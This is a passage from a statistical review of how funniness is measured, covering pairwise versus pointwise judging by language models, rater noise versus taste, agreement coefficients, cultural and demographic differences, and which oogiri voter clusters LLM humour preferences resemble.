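| Paid raters | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Humor Arena | 77% | 45% | 37% |

The pairwise version is better by 6 to 32 points. This is evidence about how language models should read jokes, not about whether people should compare jokes or rate them. The 83% also comes from pairs that researchers derived from Reddit upvotes and downvotes, which partly reflect when a joke was posted and how many people saw it.

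Ajayi and Mitra had similar trouble when language models judged jokes one at a time. They asked a model to score about 12,000 jokes on four aspects of humour and combined the scores into a total out of 100. The total was exactly 70 in 88.5% of cases. Comparisons did not solve the problem by themselves, since the judge declared a tie in about 62% of pairs when given an early version of their pairwise prompt.

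Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain the plain judge's results. It was right on only 32% of the paid raters' pairs, while guessing would be right on about 50%. If every answer named one of the two jokes, reversing the judge's choices would raise its accuracy on these pairs to 68%, above the best model's 64%. The language model may really prefer what these people reject, or it may have often declared a tie or given an unusable answer that counted as wrong. If that happened in 36% of pairs, a judge that guessed on the rest would score 32%. An error in matching answers to labels could also produce such figures. Until someone establishes the cause, 50% is a safer baseline for the feature-based models than the plain judge's scores. Pointwise scoring on Humor Arena, at 45%, did no better than guessing.

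### Testing the one-strength assumption

The caption study by Zhang and colleagues can be used to test the Bradley-Terry model, because raters compared three of the study's systems in every pairing. The three are a plain prompt to a language model, their HUMORCHAIN system without its discriminator, and the full HUMORCHAIN system.

The version without the discriminator beat the plain prompt in 85% of comparisons, or odds of 5.67 to 1. The full system beat the version without the discriminator in 74.5%, or 2.92 to 1. If each system has a single strength, the odds multiply to 16.6 to 1, so the full system should beat the plain prompt in 94% of comparisons, but it did so in only 69.5%. The same calculation also gives predictions that are too high for three other opponents.

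| Opponent of the full system | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 94% | 69.5% |
| One prompt with examples, humour theory and step-by-step reasoning | 93% | 68% |
| CLoT, an earlier caption generator | 83% | 68% |
| Existing captions from the OxfordTVG-HIC dataset | 92% | 86% |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap in the first row. The observed rate comes from 300 comparisons, so its standard error is under three points. Even if the 85% and the 74.5% were both eight points too high, the prediction would still be 87%.

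A different formula wouldn't help either. In any model that gives each system one strength, and in which a stronger system never does worse against the same opponent, the full system should beat the plain prompt at least as often as the weaker version does, which means at least 85% of the time. Yet the order of the three systems is consistent, with no cycle in which each beats the next. Ajayi and Mitra looked for such cycles among their nine models and found none, but the caption study has none either, so the absence of cycles is weak evidence that the strengths are right.

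One possible cause is that different people judged different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe ten comparison groups but list 15 comparisons, five of which involve the version without the discriminator. They may have added those five later, perhaps with other raters or other images. Different images could change the results even with the same raters, if some images suit one system better than another. The comparisons with CLoT and with the existing captions used different image collections from the rest.

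The gap could also come from how ties were counted. If the 85% and the 74.5% left ties out while the 69.5% counted them as half wins, the three rates would not be comparable. But this would explain the whole gap only if 56% of the comparisons between the full system and the plain prompt were ties. Differences in taste within one group of raters could also break the assumption, as they do with the three jokes above.

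A smaller experiment suggests that the 85% may be unusually high. Zhang and colleagues reworded the prompts of the version without the discriminator, then compared the result 100 times with the original and 100 times with the plain prompt. The reworded version was about as good as the original, winning 47.5% of comparisons against it, but it won only 72.5% against the plain prompt. Using 72.5% in place of 85% lowers the prediction for the full system from 94% to 89%, still far above 69.5%. Changing the 74.5% can't correct every prediction in the table either, because it would have to be about 29% for the first row and about 60% for the last.

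The inconsistency carries over into the published ratings. Zhang and colleagues calculated both Bradley-Terry strengths and Elo ratings from all their human comparisons. The strengths, 3.57 for the full system and 0.52 for the plain prompt, imply that the full system beats the plain prompt 87% of the time. The Elo ratings, 1555 and 1498, imply 58%. CLoT also ranks fourth of nine by Bradley-Terry strength but last by Elo.

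## Is disagreement about jokes noise or taste?

If one rater calls a pun funny and another doesn't, they may differ in taste, in which case they would probably disagree about it again next month. Or one of them may have been tired or distracted, and would change her answer on a second reading. Averaging over raters is a good way to reduce that noise, but it also discards information about how their tastes differ.

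### What goes into a rating

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, combines three things in a label: an interpretation that the population shares, a stable personal departure from it, and noise. For funniness, it helps to also separate a rater's general generosity from her reaction to a particular joke. Her rating is then

rating = overall average + joke + rater + match + noise.

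The joke term is high for a joke that people like more than most jokes, and the rater term is high for someone who gives everything high marks. The match is the rest of a rater's stable reaction to a joke, such as an accountant's special fondness for one joke about tax. If the same person rates the joke again, only the noise changes.

Suppose Anna and Ben each rate two jokes from 0 to 10.

| | Pun | Absurd joke | Average |
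|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The four ratings have a variance of 5. The two jokes have the same average, so the joke term contributes nothing. Anna is more generous than Ben, which contributes 1, or 20%. The other 80% looks like taste, since Anna prefers the pun and Ben the absurd joke. But if Anna gives the pun a 4 and the absurd joke an 8 next week, she had no stable preference and her first answers were partly noise. One round of ratings can't separate taste from noise, however many people take part.

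The rater term is ambiguous too. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* splits ratings in the same way and warns that a person who gives high ratings may have more favourable impressions or may just use the scale differently.

Researchers can separate taste from noise if many people rate the same items and each person rates them twice. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* did this with unfamiliar faces. When participants rated the faces on gender, each person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings at 0.79, so people shared nearly all of their stable judgement. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. Noise lowers both correlations, so it can't explain the gap between them.

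### The joke, the listener and the match

Rosenbusch and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to humour in five preregistered studies, using both archival and new data. The studies had between 118 and 54,905 participants, including website visitors, students and paid workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The material included funny words, written jokes, memes and videos.

Rosenbusch and colleagues used multilevel models to split the variance in the ratings. Differences between jokes explained the smallest share, and the match between rater and joke explained the largest. *Why do people laugh?*, Rosenbusch's summary, reports that the results varied noticeably with the type of material, but the choice of audience consistently mattered more than the choice of joke.

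A rating of 10 is better evidence about the rater than about the joke. According to the summary, if one rater gives a joke a 10, a randomly chosen second rater gives the same joke a 10 with probability 0.11. A rater who gives one joke a 10 gives a different, randomly chosen joke a 10 with probability 0.41.

The 0.11 also limits how common 10s can be. One person giving a joke a 10 shouldn't, on average, make a 10 from someone else less likely, so 10s can make up at most about 11% of all ratings. A rater who has given one 10 is then nearly four times as likely as the average rater to give another joke a 10. The figures would be similar if a quarter of raters gave 10s to 41% of jokes and the rest never gave any. Those raters might be easily amused, or they might use the top of the scale more readily. Neither probability measures the match, which was the largest part.

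If each person rates each joke only once, a model can't distinguish a personal match between listener and joke from noise, so any apparent match needs a further check. Some of it may reflect the listener's mood at that moment.

### Asking the same person again

In *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, Rosenbusch and Visser (2023) measured how consistently people rate the same items. In their second study, 5,502 people from Germany, the UK and the US rated ten jokes and humorous images. Then 407 of them rated the same ten again, 90% after four to seven days. The two sets of funniness ratings correlated at only 0.49.

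If the noise on the two occasions is independent, that correlation is the share of variance that is stable, so about half the variation in individual ratings was noise. A second result from the study gives a rough breakdown of the other half. A model that used each joke's average rating and each person's ratings of the other nine jokes explained 18% of the variance. Subtracting that from the stable 49% leaves about 31% for how well a particular joke consistently suits a particular person.

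Nine ratings give only an imprecise estimate of how generous a rater is, and correcting for that could move up to six percentage points from the match to the rater. The match would still account for about 25%, slightly more than joke and rater combined. If people remembered their first answers, the 49% is too high. If a mood affected all ten ratings in one session, the 18% is too high and the estimate for the match is too low. On these figures, taste accounts for a large part of the disagreement, but noise accounts for more.

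The noise also affects yes-or-no labels. Participants labelled each item a "good joke" or a "bad joke", and the best model predicted these labels 76% of the time, about as often as people's first labels matched their second. So about a quarter of the labels would have changed within a week.

A model can predict a person's verdicts on jokes more accurately than she repeats them. Suppose each person gives her usual verdict 86% of the time. Two of her verdicts on the same joke then match 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), but a model that always predicted her usual verdict would be right 86% of the time. Rosenbusch and Visser treat people's consistency as the ceiling for any prediction. That ceiling is too low, which explains how their model could beat it on the funniness ratings.

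The model improved when it included whether each person had understood each joke and whether they found it friendly or aggressive. Personality and demographics added little. This fits the idea that the match between person and joke matters, although people may also call a joke friendly because they enjoyed it.

Taste accounted for more of the disagreement when Hollingworth had students sort the same jokes into ten piles once a week for five weeks. In any one week, the students' placements of a joke differed from the group's average by 2.1 to 2.3 piles. Over the five weeks, a student's placements differed from her own average by only about 0.8 piles for the jokes she ranked highest and lowest, and about 1.4 for those nearer the middle. Variance depends on the square of these differences, so even at 1.4 piles, noise would account for less than half of the variance between students. Sorting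 the whole set at once may have made the students more consistent than people who rate jokes one by one.

### Measuring agreement

In most humour datasets, no rater judges the same joke twice. Researchers instead report an agreement coefficient, which shows how far raters agree beyond chance but not why they disagree.

Fleiss' kappa is a common choice for categories such as "funny" and "not funny":

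κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed probability that two raters of the same joke give the same answer. P_e is the probability expected by chance, given how often raters use each answer. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can allow for missing ratings and for the size of a disagreement, so that a 1 against a 5 counts for more than a 1 against a 2.

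The correction for chance matters a great deal in *HumorGen*'s human evaluation. All three raters chose the same joke in 19 of 60 pairs, an agreement of 31.7%. If they had chosen by tossing coins, they would have all agreed on 25% of the pairs on average, or 15 of 60, and on 19 or more about 15% of the time.

Kappa is based here on how often any two of the three raters agree. All three pairings of raters agree on the 19 unanimous pairs of jokes, and one pairing in three agrees on each of the other 41. Observed agreement (P_o) is therefore (19 + 41/3)/60, or 0.544. If chance agreement is 0.5, kappa is 0.09.

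*HumorGen* reports a much higher Krippendorff's alpha, 0.412, which it calls moderate agreement. This figure is inconsistent with the paper's published percentages. It includes the LLM judge as a rater, but that can't explain the higher alpha, since the judge matched only 52.4% of individual human votes. With the judge's votes included, the same arithmetic gives an alpha of at most about 0.07.

The percentages also cast doubt on the claim that the judge does well above chance. The judge matched the human majority in 58.3% of pairs, or 35 of 60, and random guessing would do at least as well about 12% of the time. If both percentages cover all 60 pairs, the judge matched the humans in only about nine of the 19 unanimous pairs.

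The *HumorGen* raters were master's students in computer science or AI, selected from 12 candidates partly because they agreed with one another on a qualifying task, so they should have agreed more than most groups. But many of the pairs contained two good jokes, and a rater with no strong preference might choose differently the next day. No rater judged the same pair twice, so the low agreement could come from noise, taste or both.

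Raters agree far more when they classify jokes. In *D-HUMOR* (2025), trained annotators with written guidelines decided whether memes were dark humour and reached a kappa of 0.70. Six PhD candidates agreed less when they sorted jokes by style of humour for *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition* (2024). The table compares these results with those from HaHackathon and from *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*, whose raters were internet volunteers.

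| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is this text meant as a joke? (HaHackathon) | α = 0.74 |
| Is this meme dark humour? | κ = 0.70 |
| Is this Spanish tweet meant as a joke? | α = 0.57 |
| Which style of humour is this? | κ = 0.28 |
| How funny is this Spanish tweet? | α = 0.16 |
| How funny is this text? (HaHackathon) | α = 0.12 |
| Which of two jokes is funnier? (*HumorGen*) | κ = 0.09 |

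*ExPUNations* (2022) found the same difference for puns. Annotators agreed moderately on whether a text was a joke and less on how funny it was.

These coefficients also depend on which jokes the researchers chose. If all the jokes are about equally good, there is little for raters to agree on and alpha will be low. Adding some obviously unfunny texts raises alpha without any change in the raters' taste. The choice of material may explain why Hollingworth's students at first agreed slightly more about the best jokes than about the worst, whereas *We Are Humor Beings* found more agreement about unfunny cartoon scenes. Even the worst jokes in Hollingworth's set were favourites of the people who had submitted them.

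### A reliable average of people who disagree

Papers on humour often report the reliability of the average rating instead, which can be high when agreement is low. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at r because they share some view of which jokes are better. If each rater's scores have a variance of 1, the shared part has a variance of r and the rest 1 − r. In an average over k raters the shared part stays at r, but the rest shrinks to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is the shared part divided by the total, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

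R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 20 raters and a correlation of 0.2 between raters, R is 4/4.8, or 0.83. If another 20 people from the same pool rated the same jokes, their average ratings would correlate at about 0.83 with the first group's. Either group's average would still predict a new person's ratings poorly.

| Raters in the average (r = 0.2) | Reliability of the average | Variance it explains in a new person's ratings |
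|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 19% |

The last column can never exceed 20%, however many raters there are. The formula doesn't distinguish noise from taste in the other 80%.

This pattern appears in real data. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings of images had a reliability of 0.976, while individual participants' ratings correlated with other people's at about 0.40. HaHackathon's alpha of 0.12 for funniness is close to a single-rater correlation. With about 18 ratings per joke, it gives the averages a reliability of about 0.72. *We Are Humor Beings* compared the average ratings of different groups and found that agreement rose with group size, then levelled off. It concluded that ten raters were enough for a reliable score. That may be true, but the score reliably describes only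 the pool's average.

A reported reliability is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to one rater or to the average of all the raters. In *Humor creation during efforts to find humorous cognitive reappraisals of threatening situations*, eight people rated how funny participants' ideas were, and their ratings had an intraclass correlation, another reliability measure, of 0.73. That is remarkably good agreement if the figure applies to a single rater, but if it applies to the average of the eight, a single rater's reliability is about 0.25.

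### JEST: how three raters reached 0.87

In *JEST*, Toplyn and Amir built a set of 80 two-sentence texts for testing programs that rate funniness. Seven professional joke writers, with more than 120 years of experience between them, scored each text from 0 to 3. They predicted how funny typical American adults would find the text rather than reporting their own amusement. That should reduce the role of personal taste, since all seven were predicting the same audience's reaction.

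The published scores use only three of the seven writers, whose average has a reliability of 0.87. Solving the Spearman-Brown formula for r gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.87 / (3 − 2 × 0.87) = 0.69

for one writer. The average of all seven has a reliability of 0.82, which sounds almost as good, but implies only 0.39 for one. Krippendorff's alpha gives nearly the same answers, 0.68 for the three and 0.40 for the seven. Three writers with the typical reliability of the seven would produce an average with a reliability of about 0.66.

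Toplyn and Amir chose the three writers who had spread their ratings most evenly over the four levels, and these three also agreed with one another most closely. Two of the other four were much stricter, with average scores of 0.35 and 0.51, compared with 0.90 to 1.74 for the rest. Leaving out the other four cut the share of texts with a majority verdict of "not funny" from 41% to 25% and raised the share of "very funny" from 18% to 35%. Toplyn and Amir defend the more generous scores partly because a chatbot should be an agreeable audience. That is a reason to prefer such scores, but it doesn't show that the strict writers were wrong about American audiences.

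The order of the texts barely changed. The average ratings from the three raters correlated at 0.95 with those from all seven, though the seven include the three. Even the 0.69 may overstate how much the raters agree about what is funny, because some of their agreement is about which texts are jokes at all. The set includes plain continuations, written by ChatGPT to be unfunny, and Toplyn and Amir selected texts that they expected to spread evenly over the scale.

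### What more raters and better instructions can remove

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement that researchers should fix, because it comes from problems such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from disagreement that they should record, because it comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. Raters disagree about jokes for both kinds of reason.

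Clearer questions help when raters disagree about what the question means. The Spanish project asked about intent separately, and its alpha for whether a tweet was humorous was 0.57, up from 0.37 in an earlier project, though the tweets and raters had also changed. Alpha for funniness was still only 0.16, and excluding careless raters, those who had failed three easy test questions, had raised it only from 0.14. Among the 11 most active raters it was 0.26, perhaps because practice made them more consistent or because people who volunteer to rate over a thousand tweets are alike.

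Even perfect instructions could remove only noise. Dividing the correlation between raters by their consistency with themselves estimates how well they would agree without noise. If HaHackathon's raters were as consistent as Rosenbusch and Visser's, their agreement on funniness would rise from 0.12 to about 0.25, and the Spanish raters' from 0.16 to 0.33. These estimates are rough because they apply one group's consistency to other groups, but they suggest that most of the disagreement would remain. Researchers could reduce it further by adjusting for strict and generous raters, as they might have done in JEST, but people would still differ in which jokes they found funny. Training raters until they gave the same answers would teach them a rule about which jokes to call funny, as the guidelines for dark humour did.

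Adding raters makes the average steadier but doesn't reduce the spread of opinion around it. To measure one person's taste more accurately, researchers have to ask that person more than once. With a consistency of 0.49, the average of four ratings from the same person would have a reliability of 0.79, by the same Spearman-Brown formula. But some jokes become less funny with repetition. Hollingworth found that puns and sharp retorts fell in raters' estimation over the weeks, while naive remarks and self-inflicted mishaps rose.

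This wear also makes it risky to discard inconsistent raters. The students whose rankings changed least from week to week tended to agree least with the group's average ranking (a correlation of −0.49). Hollingworth attributed this to the group's preferences shifting as the jokes became familiar, so a student had to change her rankings to stay close to the average. The correlation is uncertain with only ten students, but filtering for consistency could have kept the least representative raters.

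## Do the labels change with culture, community and audience?

If stable differences in taste explain much of the disagreement about jokes, a joke's label should depend on who rates it. It should also depend on what the raters know, because people rarely laugh at a joke they don't understand.

### A joke about recruiting heroes

Oogiri is a Japanese game in which players write witty answers to a prompt. *Who Laughs with Whom?* (Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2026) translates one prompt as "We are recruiting heroes. What are the eligibility requirements?" The answer is "Someone whose hometown was destroyed."

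In many fantasy stories and role-playing games, the hero sets out on a quest after enemies destroy his home. The answer turns this convention into a job requirement. A rater who doesn't know it sees only a recruiter asking for survivors of a disaster.

Suppose 60% of people who know the convention find the joke funny, and 5% of everyone else do (invented figures). In a pool of gamers, 90% of whom know the convention, 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 55%, would say yes. In a pool where only 20% know it, 16% would. A majority vote of five people would label the joke funny 58% of the time in the first pool and 3% of the time in the second. The whole difference comes from how many people know the convention, since those who know it like the joke equally often in both pools, as do those who don't.

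*The Effects of Humor in the Media*, a review of experiments, treats recognising, understanding and appreciating a joke as successive steps. A rater can answer "no" because any one of these steps fails. One rater, unfamiliar with oogiri, might not realise that the prompt invites a joke, another might miss the reference, and a third might understand the joke but find it weak.

Meaney and colleagues tried to limit such gaps in HaHackathon by recruiting only US citizens who were native English speakers. In *MemeBridge* (2026), by contrast, 63 Chinese participants interpreted 621 American memes, with two people judging each. They were worse at identifying a meme's sentiment when doing so required cultural knowledge than when it required only general knowledge. They were also worse at naming its emotion, though that difference was only marginally significant. The participants did not rate how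 funny the memes were, but a rater who misreads a meme's sentiment has probably missed its joke.

### Chinese and American raters

Experiments that compare humour across cultures usually need jokes that work in both languages, which excludes most puns and many local references. These experiments may therefore understate how much the labels for an ordinary collection of jokes would change from one culture to another.

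Cao, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Culture and Social Distance on Humor Appreciation, Sharing, and Production*, asked students to rate each joke twice from 1 to 7, once imagining its main character as a stranger and once as a relative or close friend, in either order. In one joke, a pianist sees many empty seats and thanks the audience for buying extra ones. In the first study, 419 Chinese students gave this joke an average of 3.96 when they imagined the pianist as a stranger and 3.48 when they imagined him as someone close.

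Two further studies compared Chinese and American students.

| Study and raters | About a stranger | About someone close |
|---|---|---|
| Five jokes, 110 Chinese | 4.21 | 3.51 |
| Five jokes, 94 Americans | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Eight jokes, 229 Chinese | 4.31 | 3.90 |
| Eight jokes, 250 Americans | 4.09 | 4.16 |

In the five-joke study, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations for the Chinese students and about 0.15 for the Americans. Neither American gap in the table was statistically significant. Cao and colleagues attribute the pattern to social norms, arguing that Chinese people treat a relative's embarrassment more as their own and so find it harder to see as harmless.

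The two groups found the eight jokes equally funny overall, with both giving an average rating of about 4.1 across strangers and close others. The largest cultural effect in that study was on which types of joke each group preferred, with a partial eta squared of 0.15. Partial eta squared is the share of variance that a factor explains after excluding the variance explained by other factors. Here it also excludes differences in how generous raters are overall, so 0.15 doesn't mean 15% of all the variation in the ratings. The effect of whom the joke was about also differed by culture, with a partial eta squared of 0.03 in the five-joke study and 0.09 in the eight-joke study.

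So two pools can give a set of jokes the same average and still rank the jokes differently. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only two jokes of each type, and the effect may come from those particular jokes rather than their types. The groups also differed in gender balance. Men made up 32% of the Chinese students in the eight-joke study and 60% of the Americans, and the analysis adjusted for age but not gender.

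In *Cultural Differences in Humor Perception, Usage, and Implications*, Jiang, Li and Hou (2019) reviewed research comparing attitudes to humour and concluded that people in Eastern cultures view humour less positively than Westerners do. The equal averages show that they don't necessarily give jokes lower marks. According to *Beyond Laughter* (2026), which reports five studies, Chinese people appreciate humour with profound meaning more than Americans do, which again suggests a difference in which jokes people like.

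A person's cultural outlook may also shift with the situation. In *To Be or Not To Be Humorous?*, bicultural participants in Hong Kong judged a humorous person less favourably after seeing Chinese icons than after seeing Western ones. Such priming effects have a poor record of replication, so this is weak evidence. *You Must Be Joking!* describes a study in which people interpreted sexist jokes differently if they heard them in a setting that tolerated such jokes, such as a comedy club. The same person may therefore rate a sexist joke differently on a survey website than in a comedy club.

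### Age, gender and offence

HaHackathon's raters shared a nationality and a language, so their ratings can show how much age and gender matter within one country. Meaney and colleagues found that men gave higher funniness ratings than women in 53.3% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. The difference is statistically significant because the dataset is so large. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the difference is about 0.12 standard deviations, probably less than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

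Raters aged 26 to 40 gave the highest funniness ratings and chose "I don't get it" least often. Raters aged 56 to 70 chose it most often. Women chose it more often than men, which may partly reflect a difference in how they respond to confusion. Meaney and colleagues cite an earlier study in which women who heard an incomprehensible joke tended to say that they didn't get it, while men asked questions that implied the same thing.

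Men and women differed more over offence. Raters said how offensive a text was in general, and how much it hurt them personally or on someone else's behalf. Men gave the higher rating in 47% of pairs for general offence and 41.5% for personal offence.

Jokes that raters found more offensive also tended to get lower funniness ratings, but the relationship was weak. Across 121,622 ratings, funniness had a correlation of −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence. Both kinds of offence went with lower funniness ratings among women, but among men only personal offence did, and general offence had almost no relationship with funniness. The link between offence and funniness was weakest among the youngest raters and grew with age. These correlations don't show that offence makes a joke less funny, since a rater who dislikes a joke may also be quicker to call it offensive.

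One joke begins "In my spare time, I help blind kids" and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women rated it higher than men did for general offence (2.2 against 0.17) and lower for funniness (1.3 against 2.0). A joke about two condoms passing a gay bar had the opposite result, with men finding it more offensive (2.4 against 0.85) and less funny (1.6 against 2.6).

These examples fit the idea that offence spoils a joke, but Meaney and colleagues picked them from the 40 texts with the widest gender gaps in offence. Each text had only about 9 male and 11 female raters. With HaHackathon's usual spread of ratings, the difference between the men's and women's averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The 0.7-point gap in funniness for the first joke could easily be due to chance, and the 1.0-point gap for the second is only suggestive.

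Demographic groups barely differ in how funny they find jokes on average. A gap of 0.12 standard deviations between two equally large groups accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance. Rosenbusch and Visser also found that demographics added little to their predictions of individual people's ratings. Groups with equal averages can still have opposite preferences, as the Chinese and American students did, and the results on offence suggest that gender and age matter more for some jokes than for others. Demographic groups seem most likely to differ when a joke depends on knowledge that one group lacks, or when it targets people whom one group cares about more.

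### Seven groups found from votes alone

Researchers can also look for groups of people with similar taste without asking who they are. Murakami and colleagues did this with votes from a Japanese oogiri website, where each user can cast up to three votes per prompt. They kept users who had cast at least 100 votes and answers with at least three votes from those users. This left 57,751 votes by 276 users on 14,389 answers to 908 prompts.

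They represented each user by a list of how many votes the user had given each answer. They gave less weight to answers that many users had voted for, since a vote for a popular answer reveals little about a person's particular taste. They then compressed each list to 100 numbers and grouped the users into seven clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts users with similar numbers together.

Murakami and colleagues wanted to know what each cluster liked, so they described the answers by 45 linguistic features, such as length and punctuation, and 11 humour strategies, such as wordplay and parody. GPT-5.1 assigned the strategies, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 110 labels and judged 94 correct. The team then compared answers to the same prompt, counting the one with more votes from a cluster as the winner. Each feature found only in the winner counted as beating each feature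 found only in the loser, and a Bradley-Terry model turned these wins into a score for every feature.

The team also published a Japanese version, *個別選好の異質性を考慮した大喜利ユーモア選好要因の分析* (村上, 上垣外 and colleagues, 2026), which gives the size of each cluster. The table lists the three features with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.

| Cluster | Users | Liked most | Liked least |
|---|---|---|---|
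| 0 | 25 | Parentheses, dialogue, several sentences | Self-deprecation, surreal nonsense, answers much shorter than the prompt |
| 1 | 49 | Self-deprecation, ending on an adjective, personification | Names from the prompt, exaggerated wording, ending on an ellipsis |
| 2 | 39 | Self-deprecation, miniature stories, ending on a question | Names from the prompt, ending on an ellipsis, exaggerated wording |
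| 3 | 34 | Parentheses, ending on an ellipsis, many spaces | Miniature stories, exaggeration, verbs from the prompt |
| 4 | 43 | Ending on an ellipsis, self-deprecation, parentheses | Internet slang, exaggerated wording, jokes about the game itself |
| 5 | 57 | Internet slang, exaggerated wording, names from the prompt | Surreal nonsense, ending on an adjective, very long answers |
| 6 | 29 | Surreal nonsense, names from the prompt, parody | Ending on an ellipsis, internet slang, parentheses |

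Pooling hides some of these differences. In cluster 5, slang scores 0.65 and surreal nonsense −0.23, so the model gives slang a 71% chance of beating surreal nonsense. In cluster 6, the chance is 33%. When all 276 users are pooled, it is 51%, which suggests almost no preference. Still, most clusters liked wordplay and medium-length answers, and many disliked very long ones.

The clusters are barely separated. Their silhouette score is only 0.025, whereas a score near 1 would indicate compact, well-separated groups. A typical user is therefore almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own, and tastes may vary gradually instead of falling into seven distinct types.

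The clusters may also partly reflect when people used the site. The average user voted on about 117 of the 908 prompts, and an answer a user never saw counts the same as one they saw and rejected. Two users who were active in the same months could therefore look alike. Murakami and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may mix participation with preference. They also estimated each cluster's preferences from the same votes that formed the clusters, so even arbitrary groups would show some differences. A stronger test would check whether the preferences predict votes held back from the clustering.

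### Whose taste the language models resembled

Murakami and colleagues also gave 897 of the prompts to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model picked the funniest of about 16 answers to each prompt, and did this three times with the answers shuffled. The researchers scored the features of each model's choices in the same way and correlated those scores with each cluster's.

| Compared with | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
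|---|---|---|---|
| All users pooled | −0.22 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Cluster 0 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Cluster 1 | 0.03 | −0.28 | −0.16 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Cluster 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Cluster 4 | −0.06 | −0.45 | −0.24 |
| Cluster 5 | −0.36 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
| Cluster 6 | −0.43 | −0.28 | −0.26 |

All three models were closest to cluster 0, the smallest, with 9% of the users. Their preferences correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.86, so adding a second model brings less variety than adding a person from another cluster.

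GPT-5.1 resembles cluster 0 partly because both favor long answers with dialogue. Several features measure length, so the correlation counts this preference more than once. The match is poor on other features. Self-deprecation has the lowest score of any feature in cluster 0, at −0.61, but scores 0.45 for GPT-5.1.

Murakami and colleagues then gave the models personas: a man and a woman at ages 20, 45 and 65, with a short description of each person's life and interests. The 20-year-old man, for example, is a student who knows memes and internet slang. The researchers conclude that personas can bring a model closer to a particular cluster. When Gemini took the persona of the 45-year-old woman, its correlation with cluster 0 rose from 0.39 to 0.63. With the persona of the 20-year-old man, its correlation with cluster 3 rose from 0.10 to 0.34.

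However, all six personas moved Gemini closer to cluster 0, which remained its best match. None moved it closer to cluster 5, the largest. If the personas had given Gemini the tastes of six different kinds of people, we would expect at least some of them to match different clusters best. Claude and GPT-5.1 changed less with persona. The choices made under the 20-year-old man and 65-year-old woman personas correlated at 0.49 for Gemini, 0.74 for Claude and 0.83 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's correlation with cluster 1 stayed between −0.09 and 0.03 whatever its persona.

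The website has no verified information about its users, so the study can't show whether the clusters follow demographic lines or whether the personas were realistic. For example, nobody knows whether cluster 0 contains many 45-year-old women.

### Moving a model to another community

Researchers can use a preference model to test whether one community's taste in jokes predicts another's. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained a model on each of three sets of comparisons and tested each model on all three sets.

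| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The columns are easier to interpret than the rows, because some sets are harder to predict than others. The model trained on the paid raters' choices does better on both of the other sets than on its own. The paid raters' choices may be noisier, or their pairs of jokes closer in quality, so this result doesn't show that the model captures Reddit users' taste better than the paid raters' taste.

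On Reddit, the model trained on Reddit scores 33 points above chance and the model trained on the paid raters scores 22, so two thirds of the advantage carries over. On the paid raters' judgments, their own model scores 14 points above chance and the Reddit model only 2, so about a seventh carries over. If the two communities differed only in taste, and judged the same jokes equally consistently, we would expect about the same share to carry over in both directions.

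The Reddit model may have learned habits of that forum that don't matter elsewhere. The material also differs, since the paid raters judged a mixture of human and machine-written jokes, while Humor Arena contains only one-liners by language models. To isolate the effect of the audience, researchers would need both communities to judge the same jokes.

Some preferences seem to be shared across communities. Tikhonov and Ivanov report that a clear punchline and a subverted expectation were useful predictors in all three datasets, while other features mattered only in particular communities.

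The team's first and second places at MWAHAHA also count against the view that every audience needs its own model. The team had no preference data from the contest's voters, so it used the Humor Arena model instead. For Spanish and Chinese, it had language models write jokes directly in those languages, then ranked the jokes by the same 17 features.

The high rankings are good evidence that one method can produce competitive jokes in three languages. They are weaker evidence that the three audiences share a taste, because each audience judged different jokes and the rankings may be mostly due to the strong language models that wrote the jokes. The Gemini model with a simple prompt did at least as well without any preference model. A better test would rank the same candidates with a model trained on Spanish or Chinese voters' judgments and check whether those voters liked the jokes it ranked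 highest more.

### Editors and crowds

People in the same community can also disagree because they have different roles. In *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, editors choose three finalists, while readers rate the entries. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) used both groups' favourites to test whether people and language models could tell a favourite from another caption for the same cartoon.

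Three people, two of them study authors, each answered 100 such questions. The table compares them with three models from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 and GPT-3 received written descriptions of the cartoons, while T5 received only the captions.

| Who chose | Matched the crowd's favourite | Matched the editors' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 83.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4, shown five examples | 73.3% | 68.2% |
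| GPT-3, trained on the contest | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| T5, trained on captions alone | 59.4% | 64.5% |

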